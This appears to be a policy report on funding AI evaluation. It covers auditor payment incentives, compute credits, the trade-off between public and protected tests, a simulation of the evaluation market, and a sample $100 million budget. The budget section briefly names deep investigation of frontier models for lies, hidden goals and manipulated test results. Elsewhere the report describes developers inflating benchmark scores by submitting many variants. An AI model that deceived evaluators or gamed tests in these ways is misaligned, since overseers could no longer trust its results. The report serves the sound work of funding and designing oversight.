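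Bounties for catching unsafe companies fail because companies behave safely when a good auditor is watching, so the auditor earns nothing. A payment that the government can withdraw works better, since a good auditor keeps the money for deterring unsafe behaviour. In the simulations, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies gradually copied whichever strategies paid best. Under bounties, no auditor invested in quality. When the government could withdraw the payment, many auditors invested in quality in situations where competition discouraged precautions that society wanted. Some auditors later became complacent, and unsafe companies returned.

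For good auditing to pay when companies respond in this way, the public payment has to exceed

(extra cost of good auditing)/(1 − p²)

where p is the poor auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. Shared tests can reduce this payment. Suppose good auditing costs an extra $1 million and p is zero, so the payment has to exceed $1 million. If a public evaluation suite cuts the extra cost to $500,000, the minimum payment also halves. But if the suite also lets poor auditors catch half of all unsafe companies, the minimum rises to about $670,000, because they lose their payment less often.

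Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government regulator that catches unsafe companies at the same rate. The regulator deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also punishes companies when society would prefer them to take risks and develop AI faster. The paper concludes that private auditors handle uncertainty better because they stop investing where they cannot deter anyone. This advantage shrinks when accidents harm outsiders. If that harm is, for example, a fifth as large as the benefit of getting new AI quickly, excessive regulation becomes a minor concern and larger payments are justified.

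The model makes the awkward assumption that companies can recognise a good auditor but the government cannot. If accreditation gave the government the same information, the government could simply pay good auditors more. The scheme also worked less well with ten AI companies than with 50, and only a handful of companies develop frontier AI.

Withdrawing payments also has practical problems. The government has to find the failures that auditors miss, so it needs its own monitoring staff even if private firms do most of the audits. A dangerous flaw might not be discovered for years, by which time a small auditor may have spent the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that firms may not want to enter a business in which one missed danger could ruin them. Holding back only part of the payment for a few years would reduce that risk but also weaken the incentive to audit carefully.

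### Grants and compute credits for researchers

A compute credit is a prepaid right to use processors or an AI model. Universities often have researchers but not enough processors, so credits can help them run studies they could not otherwise afford. At the costs of the two studies described earlier, $5 million in credits would cover the computing for about 1,500 small studies of open models or 25 studies of realistic tests on frontier models.

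Computing credits are especially useful with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Goyal and colleagues could examine the hidden layers of four language models without asking the developers for special access. With a closed model, credits usually buy only the model's answers. Stein and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors develop their methods on open models and transfer them to closed ones. The differences between Mistral's model and the others suggest that some methods will need adjusting.

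A cash grant is more flexible than computing credits because it can also pay salaries. If two people earning $350,000 a year each spend six months on a study, their salaries would cost $350,000, and most studies spend much less than that on computing. Credits alone would favour teams that already have staff. However, a public body can buy processor time in bulk and give researchers more of it than they could buy separately.

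Who supplies the credits also matters. A developer can provide access to its own model cheaply, as Anthropic did for the study of realistic tests, but it can refuse to renew the credits after an unfavourable result. If a public body buys the credits and independent reviewers choose the recipients, the developer has less influence, although it could still limit how outsiders use the model.

### Open tests or protected tests?

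The institute also has to decide how many of its tests to publish, because protected tests last longer but cost more to run.

Suppose the institute wants to maintain 500 hard tasks, worth about $11.5 million at $23,000 each. If published tasks wear out at a rate of 1 a year, which means they lose 63% of their value over a year if none are replaced, keeping the set at full value costs $11.5 million a year. If protected tasks wear out at a rate of 0.3, it costs about $3.5 million. The $8 million saved would pay for 23 employees, so protection is cheaper if the institute needs fewer than 23 people to guard the tasks and run them for others. These rates are invented, and protected tasks could wear out faster if auditors run them on developers' machines, where the developer may be able to record them.

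Publishing most tasks and scoring models only on the rest makes the results less precise. If 150 of the 500 tasks are protected, random error in the score is about 1.8 times as large as when models are scored on all 500. For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error rises from 2.2 percentage points to 4.1.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, examine the further problem that a secret test may measure something different from the public one. Their simulation covers 40 months and includes six AI companies, 51 groups of customers, a test provider, a regulator, a media outlet and four kinds of funders. Language models make the main decisions for the companies, regulator and funders in some runs, and fixed rules do in others.

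When Dave and colleagues changed all 13 tests from public to secret, the gap between test scores and customers' satisfaction shrank on ten tests but grew on three. One of the three measured clinical reasoning, which depended mainly on medical knowledge. The secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, where the simulated companies were stronger, so scores rose even though the models had become no more useful to doctors.

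Dave and colleagues chose by hand how much each test depended on each ability. With a different set of initial tests, the gap for clinical reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. So the simulation can't show which real tests secrecy would harm, but it gives an institute a reason to pay outside experts to compare its protected tasks with the public description of the test.

The simulation gives public funders almost no guidance. Its venture capitalists, corporations, governments and foundations finance AI companies, not tests or auditors. In the rule-based runs, the simulated government favours companies with few incidents and a growing market share. Dave and colleagues assumed both this behaviour and that money tends to follow high scores, so neither is a finding.

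They also tried a version in which the test provider charges AI companies for extra submissions and early access. In two runs with language models, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly and the market became less concentrated. But 30 runs with fixed rules gave weak evidence that the market becomes more concentrated, so the evidence is too thin to draw a conclusion about concentration.

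Selling extra submissions is still a poor way to fund a test, because a company can submit many versions of a model and report only the best score. If it submits ten equally good versions, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. If random errors have a standard deviation of two points, the company gains about three points without improving its model. Meta tested 27 private variants on the public ranking Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Public money would let a test provider limit submissions without losing income.

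### Should countries specialise?

If several countries fund tests, they can each cover different dangers or check one another's work. Suppose an evaluation suite has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. The first suite cuts the chance of a miss by 80 percentage points, from 100% to 20%. A second suite that fails independently cuts it by another 16 points, to 4%. Countries should therefore cover a new danger before duplicating a suite, unless the danger already covered is more than five times as important.

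Duplicating tests is less useful if both teams use the same methods, because they are likely to miss the same things, but more useful if one country might hide or soften its results. When the American institute stopped publishing its research, a foreign institute with its own tests could still have warned other governments.

Countries can avoid some duplication by sharing tests but running them separately. If a second country runs an existing suite of 100 tasks on one model at $300 a task, it spends $30,000, whereas writing a new suite would cost $2.3 million. Its results would reveal a false report by the first country, but not a flaw in the tasks.

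Specialisation also depends on access to models. A country where a frontier developer is based can more easily require it to open its models to inspectors, so it makes sense for that country to pay for secure facilities. Others could write tests in their own languages or for their own power grids and banks. They would need some guarantee that they could see the secure facilities' results, because otherwise they would have to rely on another government's account of the most dangerous systems.

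### Two ways to divide $100 million

The table shows how a $100 million annual budget might be divided for each of two goals. Broad screening checks 40 models a year for known dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks, using only the models' answers. Deep investigation examines the leading models of five developers for lies, hidden goals and manipulated test results. The quantities and the prices of private audits are assumptions.

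| Purchase | Broad screening | Deep investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks at $22,800 each | 1,500 tasks, $34.2 million | 400 tasks, $9.1 million |
| Computing power | 40 models × 1,500 tasks × $300, $18.0 million | 5 models × 400 tasks × $3,000, $6.0 million |
| Institute staff at $350,000 each | 50 people, $17.5 million | 100 people, $35.0 million |
| Private auditors | 40 audits at $400,000, $16.0 million | 5 audits at $2 million, $10.0 million |
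| Grants and compute credits | $8.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Secure site, spread over ten years | None | $20.0 million |
| Reserve for incidents and repeat tests | $6.3 million | $7.9 million |
| Total | $100 million | $100 million |

About half the money for broad screening goes to tasks and computing. Private auditors run the tests, and institute staff maintain the suite and check the auditors' work. For deep investigation, more than half the money goes to institute staff and the secure site. Private auditors examine the developers' management and security, and the grants support research on higher assurance levels and on lie detectors that work on unfamiliar lies.

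The cost of running tasks is the biggest uncertainty in the screening budget. At $3,000 a task instead of $300, computing would cost $180 million, more than the whole budget. The institute could bring that back down to $18 million by giving each model a random selection of 150 tasks. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error of its score would rise from 1.3 percentage points to 4.1.

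Deep investigation would take longer to start. An institute with 29 employees that grows by half each year needs about three years to reach 100. In the first year it could employ at most about 44 people, so nearly $20 million of its staff budget would be unspent. Some of that money could go to grants or to building the secure site.

If developers refused to let inspectors examine their models' internals, most of the $61 million for staff, computing and the secure site would buy little more than ordinary tests of the models' answers. A government without a legal right of access or signed agreements with developers should therefore start with broad screening. Auditors can do this with the access any paying customer has, but only after each model is released.
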